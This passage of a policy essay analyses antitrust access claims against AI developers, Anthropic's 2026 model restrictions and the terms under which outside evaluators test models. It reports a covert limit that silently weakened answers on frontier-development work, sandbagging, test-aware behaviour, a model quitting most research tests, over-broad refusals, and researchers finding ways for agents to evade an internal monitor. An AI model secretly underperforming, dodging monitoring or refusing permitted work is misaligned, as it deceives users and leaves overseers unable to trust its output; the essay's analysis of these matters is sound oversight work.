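The table applies the conditions from *MCI* and *Bronner* to a coding startup that has lost its account, a rival developer that wants to train on the model's outputs, and an outside evaluator that a developer has turned away.

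| Condition | Coding startup | Rival developer | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MCI* 1: a monopolist controls the facility | Doubtful | Only if one model's outputs are a market | Only if one model is a market |
| *MCI* 2: a competitor cannot reasonably duplicate it | Fails | Fails | No duplicate exists, but the evaluator isn't a competitor |
| *MCI* 3: the monopolist has denied a competitor its use | Met | Met | Fails |
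| *MCI* 4: the monopolist could provide it | Usually met | Met technically | Usually met for ordinary API access |
| *Bronner* 1: refusal would eliminate all competition from the claimant | Fails | Fails | Fails unless the two compete |
| *Bronner* 2: no objective justification | Depends on the reason | Doubtful, since the developer can cite copying | Depends on the reason |
| *Bronner* 3: no actual or potential substitute | Fails | Fails | Met |

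**The coding startup** loses mainly because it can buy another model. In Europe it may be able to avoid the *Bronner* conditions by arguing that the developer built its API for others to use, but it must still prove dominance. Its case would be stronger if one developer led in coding by a year or more and no open-weight model came close. A government ban on open-weight models would remove the cheapest fallback, but Mozilla reports that Washington debated one in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

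Brookings worries about a different change, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all shut out companies that compete with their applications. The startup would then lose access to every leading closed model, even though no single developer was a monopolist. If each developer had decided on its own, American law would give the startup little help, and it would have to rely on open-weight models.

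**The rival developer** has a weaker claim. Another model's outputs can save it money and time, but it can also hire experts, use an open-weight model as a teacher, or run its own reinforcement learning. Defining the market as one model's outputs would establish a monopoly, but these alternatives would still count against the rival under the second *MCI* condition. Under *AliveCor*, a monopolist also needn't provide something just because it would help a competitor make a better product.

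That could change if AI took over most of the work of AI research. A rival would then want the leading model more for the research it could do than for its answers as training data. If the rival's own models could not do that work, the rival would fall further behind each month, and the leading model might become indispensable in the sense *Bronner* requires. The developer's objection to helping a competitor would be as strong as it is now.

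**The outside evaluator** is the only one of the three with no substitute for the model it wants to use. A better Kimi or Gemini doesn't help someone find out whether Claude deceives its users. But a university laboratory doesn't sell anything in competition with Anthropic, so excluding it doesn't remove a competitor from any market. A rival developer that wants to run tests does compete with Anthropic, but it can build its own model without comparing it to Claude.

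A company that publishes a paid guide to AI models would come closest to a valid claim. It could cite *Magill*, but the broadcasters in that case sold their own guides, whereas AI developers publish their test results free to promote their models. The company can also learn a good deal from an ordinary paid account, so it might struggle to show that deeper access was essential.

More competition between developers would not help evaluators, because each developer would still control all access to its own model. Evaluators' legal position would improve if developers began to sell evaluation services, because independent testers would then be competitors. It might also improve if businesses had to commission an independent test before using a model. Testing firms would then compete for that work, and a dominant developer that gave access to one firm and refused another could face a discrimination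 claim under Article 102, even if it sold no testing itself.

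## Is safety a valid reason to withhold or weaken a model?

Safety is a good reason to keep a model from people who might do serious harm with it. It is a weaker reason to keep the model from competitors, because the developer profits from excluding them and usually decides alone whether the danger is real. In 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude models for both purposes. Older disputes over telephones and nail guns help show which of its restrictions are easier to defend.

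### Models for approved customers only

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not put the model on general sale, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. It offered access to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. According to Anthropic's safety document for the model, the *System Card* (2026), the company's written policy on dangerous capabilities did not require it to withhold the model from general sale.

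Anthropic therefore chose to restrict the model and picked the partners itself. The decision still looks sincere, because the company gave up general sales of its best model. But its own employees were using the model six weeks before the announcement, and their use was not limited to cybersecurity.

In June Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to customers who already had the Preview, and Axios reported that Anthropic would deploy the model in collaboration with the US government. Verdict reported that the company planned to admit more cybersecurity and life sciences organisations over time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that by November organisations in either field could apply through a verification programme. Anthropic charges approved customers the same price for Mythos 5.2 as for the more restricted Fable 5.2.

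OpenAI opened a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can apply for access for a whole team. In 2025 Google offered an experimental security model, Sec-Gemini, to selected organisations and professionals for research. In all three schemes the developer decides who gets access.

There is good evidence that the dangers behind Anthropic's restrictions are real. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes an exercise in which six teams used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an engineered rice disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease did better than all three teams that had one. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the model can replace some rare expertise that an attacker might also need. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping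 to create new biological weapons, though less clearly than earlier models had. It still restricted advanced biology in Fable 5.

The US government was worried too. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive entry for the system card, says Anthropic suspended both models on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, because of a US export-control directive. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the controls followed the discovery of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Both models were back by 1 July, Fable 5 with a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

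These restrictions also affect people with harmless projects. Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions and that some of those interruptions would be mistakes. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models, complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to a weaker model. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected that the company was refusing to help people who apply AI to cancer. He thinks keeping such abilities in a few hands slows scientific progress.

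### The hidden limit in Fable 5

When Fable 5 came out on 9 June, it had a further restriction that Anthropic disclosed only in the 319-page system card. If a request concerned frontier model development, Fable 5 gave a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user. The restriction covered pretraining pipelines (the systems that run a model's first and largest round of training), the infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design.

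*Behold Mythos!* lists the methods that Anthropic named: changing the wording of a request before the model processes it, retraining a small part of the model, and using steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. A customer would get a normal-looking answer and might blame a failed experiment on their own idea.

Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks*, the company expected it to affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations. But very few organisations build frontier models, so a limit on that small a share could still affect every competitor.

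The first version of the *System Card* attributed the limit to recent models' ability to speed up their own development. The revised version of 11 June adds that Anthropic feared helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though the company was unsure how serious this risk was. It also says that a technical limit would stop the companies most willing to break Anthropic's ban on building competing models.

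The limit therefore served a safety purpose and also enforced the no-competing clause. The revised document's table of contents still refers to "competitive use safeguards". This heading suggests that at least some people at Anthropic saw the limit as protection against rivals, though a heading is weak evidence of motive.

Anthropic's own findings also make the danger look less urgent. In the same system card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers and had not caused a sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress. METR (2026), an independent group that measures what AI models can do, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and reached a similar view. The model solved some that no public model had solved, but it made poor choices on an open-ended research task. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably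 automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. These findings don't refute Anthropic's worry, because a model can speed up a rival's work without automating it, but they make it hard to argue that the danger was so pressing that Anthropic could not tell customers.

### The objections and the apology

Within hours of the release, researchers and policy experts were attacking the limit online. Nathan Lambert objected most to the secrecy. He said it was appalling that Anthropic would take away his access to leading models "in an under the table fashion", and called the company anti-science.

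Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. He concluded that the frontier would keep advancing and that power would become more unequal. Disclosure alone could not answer this objection. Anthropic could reply that the world is safer if the most careful developer leads, but this assumes that Anthropic is the most careful developer, which a company is badly placed to judge about itself.

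Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the episode would damage trust in safety claims generally. He wrote that "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". If he is right, a doubtful safety claim makes it harder for developers to defend well-founded ones, including those behind the restrictions on cyberattacks and biology.

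Anthropic backed down on 10 June, apologising and saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. If users can see a safeguard, they can keep rewording a request until it gets through, so a visible safeguard has to catch a wider range of requests and takes longer to build. Anthropic said it had hidden the limit to release Fable 5 quickly while interfering with few innocent users.

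Under the new system, a flagged request in Anthropic's apps goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. A company using the API gets a refusal with a stated reason, unless it has chosen to have the older model answer instead. Anthropic warned that false alarms might increase.

Even an accurate filter can produce many false alarms when the requests it looks for are rare. Suppose that 300 in every million requests concern frontier development. A filter that catches all of them, but also flags one in a thousand harmless requests, would stop about 1,000 harmless requests, or more than three for every request about frontier development.

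A pilot experiment gives a rough idea of how much being moved to an older model slows a researcher. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program for retraining a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Anthropic's fallback model is newer than Opus 4.6, so the slowdown would probably be smaller.

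Some users could still miss the switch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had measured. Willison welcomed the notice but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely.

### Fable 5.2 and limits set in training

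Anthropic limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills in training, before releasing the model on 9 November 2026. Outsiders will find such a limit harder to detect than a filter, which can produce a notice every time it acts. A model that has learned less about a subject gives a worse answer, and the customer can't tell whether the weakness is deliberate.

An evaluator would also want to rule out sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it can. One test is to retrain the model briefly on the task. If its results improve sharply after a few examples, it probably already had the skill.

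METR's results for Mythos 5.2, a close relative of Fable 5.2, are evidence against a general refusal or underperformance on AI development work. METR (2026) found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results can be checked, mainly because it did well at speeding up the training of a small language model, which is itself AI development work. But METR tested an early version in September, and Anthropic could have limited particular skills in the released Fable 5.2 without affecting that result.

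Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, highlights a less favourable figure in Anthropic's own system card: Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. Anthropic denies that it trains Claude to sabotage work. Customers can also notice quitting more easily than the weakened answers of June. The figure alone can't show whether the cause was a limit set in training, a cautious refusal or a lack of persistence. Comparing the model with a version without such a limit would help separate these explanations.

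The speed of AI research inside Anthropic has become a more serious issue. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites a METR estimate from November that AI was making the company's research about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly as much as 3 times. At 1.9 times its normal pace, Anthropic would do almost 23 months' work in a year. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic still did not treat its model as crossing the company's threshold for automated research.

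The estimate makes Anthropic's fear of accelerating other developers more credible than it was in June. It also makes Howard's complaint more serious, because Anthropic keeps the full benefit for itself. But rivals have capable models of their own, so they lose only the difference between those models and Claude.

### The telephone company's safety argument

AT&T made a similar defence to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies. For decades, AT&T let customers attach only AT&T-supplied devices to its telephones. It argued that other attachments harmed the telephone service. The ban covered the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that clipped over the mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear a call. The FCC sided with AT&T in 1955, partly because the cup made speech harder to understand at the other end.

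An appeals court overturned that decision in *Hush-A-Phone v. United States* (1956). It noted that a caller could get much the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece. The court held that AT&T could not forbid customers to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

The Carterfone was a cradle for a telephone handset that let the caller talk to someone on a two-way radio. In 1968 the FCC found that it did not harm the network and struck down AT&T's general ban on outside devices. AT&T could still exclude devices that were actually harmful.

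AT&T then required many customers with outside equipment to rent a protective device from the telephone company. A National Academy of Sciences panel supported its concern in 1970, concluding that uncontrolled connections could damage the network and injure its workers. But the panel thought technical standards and a certification scheme could prevent this. The FCC adopted public standards in 1975, and after they survived a court challenge, any manufacturer whose equipment met them could sell it for direct connection. In 1983 an appeals court upheld an antitrust verdict for Litton, an equipment maker that had accused AT&T of using the protective device to keep competitors out.

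AT&T's history shows that a company can have a genuine safety concern and still use it to exclude competitors. A developer's filters resemble AT&T's protective device in one respect, which is that the company that gains from exclusion designs them and decides when they apply. But AT&T, as a regulated monopoly, had a legal duty to serve the public that frontier developers do not have. The telephone cases therefore help more in judging a safety claim than in establishing a right to access a model.

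### Hilti and the policing of rivals' products

In the United States, a developer acting alone will seldom need a safety defence, because courts rarely order a firm to supply a rival. In Europe, a dominant firm has to prove its justification.

Hilti made nail guns, the cartridges that power them, and nails. Smaller companies sold nails that fitted its guns. Hilti tried to stop customers from buying its cartridges without its nails, and said that the other companies' nails were unsafe. In *Hilti v Commission* (1991), the EU's General Court rejected this defence. Britain, where the dispute arose, had laws against selling dangerous products and authorities to enforce them, but Hilti had not asked those authorities to act. The court held that it is not a dominant firm's role to take steps on its own initiative to eliminate products it regards as dangerous or inferior. The Court of Justice upheld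 the judgment in 1994.

This reasoning fits Anthropic's limit on frontier development fairly well. Anthropic said it feared that other developers would build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards, which is a judgment about competitors' products. If Anthropic were dominant, it would have to explain why it should be the one to make that judgment.

The limits on cyberattacks and biology are easier to distinguish from *Hilti*, because the danger lies in what a customer might do with Anthropic's own product. Similarly, a chemical company that refuses to sell ingredients for explosives to buyers it doesn't know is not policing its competitors, even if one of those buyers is sometimes a competitor.

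### What if there is no public standard?

Anthropic's best reply is that Hilti could turn to the British authorities, and it has no equivalent. No public standard yet defines which models are too dangerous to sell or which developers have adequate safeguards. A company that waited for such a standard before restricting access might help someone cause a catastrophe in the meantime.

Safety is a strong reason to withhold or weaken a model's help with biology and cyberattacks, because wrongly allowing access can do far more harm than wrongly refusing it. A developer that wrongly refuses a biologist can correct the error in days, but nobody can recall a pathogen once it has spread. By contrast, AT&T's network could recover from a badly made device, so regulators could let customers experiment before there were standards.

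The argument is weaker for frontier development. Refusing to help a rival prevents harm only if Claude's help would have made a real difference, the rival would then have built a dangerous system, and its safeguards would have failed. If the rival can get nearly as much help from its own model, refusing has little effect on safety or competition. If Claude is far ahead, refusing may slow the rival considerably, which increases both the possible safety benefit and the harm to competition.

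Public authorities can also intervene. The export-control directive of June took effect three days after Fable 5's release. Such an order is crude, but it shows that a developer with evidence of an urgent danger can take that evidence to a government rather than act only on its own judgment. The lack of a standard is a better reason for a temporary limit with a review date than for a permanent one.

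### Telling a safety limit from a pretext

Disclosure is the easiest test to apply. Developers should tell customers that a limit exists and when it has affected their work. They may reasonably keep the exact triggers secret, since publishing them would help people evade the limit. They have no comparable reason to present a weakened answer as their best effort, and Anthropic's quick reversal in June suggests that the company could do without this practice.

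A narrow limit restricts the dangerous ability and leaves the rest of the model alone. The number of requests affected is a poor measure of narrowness, as the hidden limit shows. A better test is whether the limit depends on how dangerous the ability is or on what business the customer is in. If a developer refused to let a rival use Claude to summarise emails and cited safety, the explanation would be hard to believe.

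Equal treatment is more difficult. A developer's staff have to use a dangerous model to test it, so the rule can't hold them to every limit that customers face. But a developer that considers a use too risky for others should either restrict its own commercial use in the same way or explain which precautions make its own use safer. It should then be willing to supply others who take the same precautions. If Anthropic sold a security product built on Mythos while refusing Mythos to equally careful security companies, the restriction would look like a way of winning customers.

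Outside checking matters because the developer has an interest in the answer. A tester would need to confirm that the ability is dangerous, that the limit reduces the danger, and that the limit doesn't block many other uses. The table applies the four tests to Anthropic's 2026 restrictions.

| Restriction | Do customers know? | Is it narrow? | Does it bind Anthropic's staff? | What have outsiders checked? |
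|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos for approved organisations | Yes | No, it withholds a whole model, though Fable offers most of the same abilities | No | Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5's cyber abilities |
| Fable 5's cyber and biology limits | Yes | Partly, since they also block harmless questions | No, staff use Mythos | Outside experts tested the dangerous abilities, and the Institute tested the cyber safeguards |
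| Fable 5's hidden limit on frontier development | Only from the system card | Yes in subject, but aimed at work that rivals do | No | METR tested the model's research ability |
| The visible limit that replaced it | Yes, each time | Less so, because of false alarms | No | The same METR test |

The cyber and biology limits have the most outside evidence supporting them. The limit on frontier development now passes the disclosure test, but it appears that no one has independently tested whether it slows dangerous work. Anthropic can also still do the work that this limit stops others from doing.

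If Anthropic objects to other developers because they may lack "commensurate safeguards", as it has said, it could publish the safeguards it requires and let an independent body decide which developers have them. A rival that qualified could then use Claude for the restricted work, much as any manufacturer could connect a telephone to the network once there was a public standard to meet. Anthropic could still refuse that rival for commercial reasons, but it would have to disclose that those were its reasons.

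## What keeps outside evaluators from testing a model, and what is lost?

Anyone with a paid account can test most frontier models and publish the scores. But an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do without its safeguards, or why it behaves as it does, needs access that only the developer can give. Developers gave much more of this access in 2026, but they still choose the evaluators and usually keep some control over what those evaluators publish.

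### What can each level of access reveal?

An evaluator with an ordinary API account can measure how the product behaves for customers. A simple test is to ask 1,000 factual questions and count the invented answers. The developer's published scores can't replace this kind of test, because the developer chose the questions.

An ordinary account is much less useful for measuring dangerous abilities. If an evaluator asks 100 questions about modifying a virus and a filter blocks 95 of them, the evaluator learns about the filter but not what the model would tell someone who got past it. Finding that out requires API access with the safeguards removed or loosened. Mowshowitz quotes results from a biology exercise Anthropic ran with Claude Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days,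 compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. If an outsider tried the same exercise with Fable, its biology filter would probably block many of their requests.

Some tests also require the model's written reasoning. Suppose a model writes a sorting program that works only on the examples in the test. The evaluator can see that the program is bad, but not whether the model misunderstood the task or noticed that nobody would check other inputs. The model's reasoning may show which happened. When METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave the evaluators ten business days of API access with visible reasoning, along with scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member.

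A model can also recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Anthropic looked for this by examining the model's internal activity, as the blogger cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. An evaluator who can read only the reasoning would miss the unspoken cases, but one with access to the weights could suppress the internal signal and see whether the model then behaves worse. The blogger complains that Anthropic reported little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

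Even with the weights, an evaluator can't tell whether a developer monitored its training runs properly or ignored a warning. An evaluator needs company records and staff who will answer questions to find that out. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, it received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. In a similar review the following March, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. An evaluator doesn't need every lower level of access first, and can review a company's records without access to the weights.

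### Do developers' terms forbid testing?

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) examined how far outsiders can check the models of nine developers that sell API access. One person scored the developers on 29 questions, using public documents and standard API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not score the developers again.

Six of the nine developers failed the question about benchmarking. Only Cohere, a Canadian developer, expressly bans it, in a clause against using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". Abraham and Bucknall also failed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI because their clauses against building competing products "can plausibly extend" to benchmarking.

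That standard is looser than the study's own scoring rules, which cover terms that ban benchmarking or "would reasonably prevent" independent evaluation. A clause that a lawyer could stretch to cover a test doesn't necessarily prevent it. A university group that publishes Claude's score in mathematics isn't building a competitor, and researchers regularly publish such scores for all five companies' models. On a strict reading, one developer in nine bans benchmarking generally. The other five have clauses that are mainly a risk to rivals, and perhaps to companies that sell evaluation tools.

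Abraham and Bucknall's main example of a developer using a no-competing clause against benchmarking is Anthropic cutting off OpenAI's access. But OpenAI was a rival, and an Anthropic spokesperson told *WIRED* at the time that OpenAI would keep access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Vague clauses can still do harm, because a cautious university lawyer may advise against a project Anthropic would not have objected to.

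The study's other main finding, which may be a bigger problem for evaluators, is that none of the nine developers lets an outsider confirm that the model answering through the API is the one described in its safety documents. DeepSeek served ten documented releases under the single name "deepseek-chat" over 19 months. An evaluator who finds a fault may therefore be unable to prove which version had it. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents, which suggests that developers could offer such a check too.

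### Older bans on publishing test results

Cohere's clause resembles one that database companies have used since the 1980s. In 1983 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, helped publish a comparison of databases in which Oracle's product did badly. Oracle then barred customers from publishing test results without its permission, and other database companies copied the clause. Researchers who wanted to publish comparisons often had to call the products "System A" and "System B", which made the results much less useful to buyers.

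A New York court rejected a similar ban in *People v. Network Associates* (2003). Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software, told customers not to publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. It had invoked the ban against a trade magazine that criticised its firewall. The state's attorney general sued, and the judge ordered the company to stop using the wording because it was deceptive. This was partly because it presented the ban as one of the "rules and regulations" for using the software, so customers might think that something other than the company's contract forbade publication. A developer that states its ban plainly in the contract could therefore argue that the ruling doesn't apply to it.

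The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 is broader in one respect. It voids even clearly worded terms in standard contracts that stop individuals from publishing reviews, "performance assessments" and similar analyses of a product. A student who accepts a developer's standard terms could rely on it to publish test results. But the Act protects individuals, so it may not help a university or company with its own API contract. It also doesn't require a developer to keep serving someone who publishes results.

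Some technology companies have since replaced their bans with conditions. In 2021 the data company Databricks began letting anyone publish benchmarks of its product, but competitors that did so had to allow tests of their own products in return.

### Account bans and legal threats

A developer can stop an unwelcome test more easily by closing the tester's account. In early 2024 the film artist Reid Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus showed that Midjourney, an image generator, could produce near-copies of film frames. Midjourney banned Southen. Its terms at the time warned users who knowingly infringed copyright that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

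Later that year, OpenAI emailed users who had asked its o1 model about its hidden reasoning, warning that they could lose access. One of them, Marco Figueroa, managed Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in generative AI, and he complained that the warning hindered safety research. OpenAI may have mistaken him for someone trying to train another model on o1's outputs.

Lawsuits are rarer, and no frontier developer is known to have sued someone for testing its model. The nearest example comes from social media, where X, which has since merged with the AI developer xAI, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over research that used posts collected from the site. A federal judge dismissed the case the next year, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. Even if a nonprofit wins such a case, its legal fees can exceed what it spent on the research.

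In 2024, the US Copyright Office considered exempting AI safety research from a law against breaking digital locks. It refused, largely because it thought researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from that law. For example, an exemption would not have restored Southen's account.

### How independent are invited evaluators?

Outside evaluators now run the most revealing tests by agreement with the developer. METR published the terms of its evaluation of Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Anthropic did not pay for the work. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text for Anthropic's safety document.

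METR had to approve the text, so Anthropic could not make it endorse a claim that METR thought false. But an evaluator that hopes to be invited back may accept softer wording, and readers might not know. The terms of other recent agreements vary considerably.

| Evaluation | What the evaluator could see | What the developer could do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | The model through an API, and some company information | Review and edit it, subject to METR's approval |
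| METR's review of Anthropic's risks from misaligned models (October 2026) | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto it or remove any part |
| METR on the speed of Anthropic's research (November 2026) | Extensive company information | Remove non-public information |
| Transluce at OpenAI (from December 2026) | Selected models, their reasoning, and internal tests | Request removal of non-public information; no publishing on internal-only models |
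| Apollo Research at OpenAI (announced November 2026) | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Developers don't always use these powers. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write that Anthropic removed nothing and that its feedback did not change their conclusions. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had left out of a report on an OpenAI model, including longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said that the cuts did not affect the conclusions.

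Anthropic cut much more from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a real commercial and safety concern, but outsiders cannot judge whether each cut was necessary. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, so readers know how much they must take on trust.

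The evaluators at OpenAI have similar rights. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, arranged a six-week pilot in which OpenAI approves the evaluators' staff and decides on each request for more access. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

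OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's safety pilot much more restrictive than that, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo says OpenAI narrowed its project, which may leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

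Anthropic went further in October, when it supplied six METR employees with workspace and company equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Gyges had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that such an arrangement could not work. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and Gyges doubts that METR would meet the independence rules for accountants. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access at any time, a power that a bank does not have over its government supervisor.

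Gyges is right that METR has no power over Anthropic. But depending on Anthropic's goodwill hasn't made METR's work worthless, since it has published conclusions that the company would probably have preferred to avoid.

### What have outsiders found?

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, and each relaxed some safeguards for the other. They published the results on 27 August, a few weeks after Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered far more of them but also made more things up. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely than Claude or o3 to help simulated users with harmful requests, including making drugs and planning attacks.

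Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published such a comparison before. They were well suited to the work because they had skilled staff and tests already built for their own models. Each also had an interest in making the other look bad, but the published results show no obvious sign of this bias. OpenAI reported a weakness in its own models, and Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 about as well behaved as Claude, or better.

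In a second example, two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR published the results in October 2026. The researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. Tests of a public model could not have revealed this gap, because it was in the company's procedures.

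METR's work at Anthropic also exposed a difference between what the company wrote publicly and what it wrote privately. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it wrote that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

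The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, but Anthropic had treated a doubling of its pace of progress as a sign of danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without METR's review, the public would have had only Anthropic's more reassuring assessment.

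### The safe harbor proposal

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at MIT, and 22 co-authors including Southen and Henderson proposed protections that would also cover researchers whom no developer has invited. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules for reporting flaws responsibly, and not to close those researchers' accounts. A university or another trusted body could decide who qualifies, so that a developer would not be judging its own critics. More than 300 people signed an open letter in support.

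*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, also endorsed safe harbors for outside evaluators. Abraham and Bucknall want safe harbors written into law and extended to benchmarking. They suggest that researchers could qualify by publishing their methods, notifying the developer and having no commercial purpose. The last condition would exclude the tests OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models, which were among the most useful evaluations of 2025. A reciprocal rule like the one Databricks adopted would suit rivals better.

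Developers have adopted only parts of the proposal. Their policies for reporting security flaws often include a promise not to sue, but this mainly covers flaws in software, not harmful behaviour by a model. In 2025 OpenAI offered to pay $25,000 for a way around GPT-5's biological safeguards that worked on every question, but participants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed an EU code of practice that includes a promise not to retaliate against qualifying evaluators, and some laws now require developers to give public bodies access. No leading developer appears to have promised to protect good-faith safety research regardless of who does it.

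### Objections to wider access

**Misuse** is the most serious worry about giving researchers access without safeguards, since a criminal can claim to be a researcher. It is a weaker objection to a safe harbor for researchers using ordinary accounts, because the filters would stay on and a researcher could get nothing that other customers couldn't try to get. The developer would lose only its freedom to ban someone who qualified. It would need a quick way to check claims of good faith, because distillers have already used security research programmes to open fraudulent accounts.

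**Leaks** become more likely as more people hold sensitive information. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and probed its systems in May. The stolen key worked only for public models, and METR believes nobody reached sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises and equipment, as they do at Anthropic and OpenAI, but this makes them more dependent on the developer.

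**Cost** matters most to evaluators without a sponsor. Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks, each using 200,000 tokens of input and 20,000 of output. At Claude Fable 5.1's prices, one run costs $3,000, and ten runs to average out chance cost $30,000. OpenAI is paying for Transluce's computing, but a developer could not pay for every applicant's, and its staff have limited time to answer questions. A safe harbor for people who pay for their own accounts would cost the developer much less.

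Bad tests can mislead the public even when the evaluator is honest. METR, one of the most experienced evaluators, acknowledged that its software tasks could not establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra concludes that the evidence itself should be public, because outsiders can't improve the methods if they see only a verdict. On that view, weak tests are a reason to make evaluators publish their methods and for developers to remove less from evaluators' reports.

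## Who can require a developer to let evaluators in?

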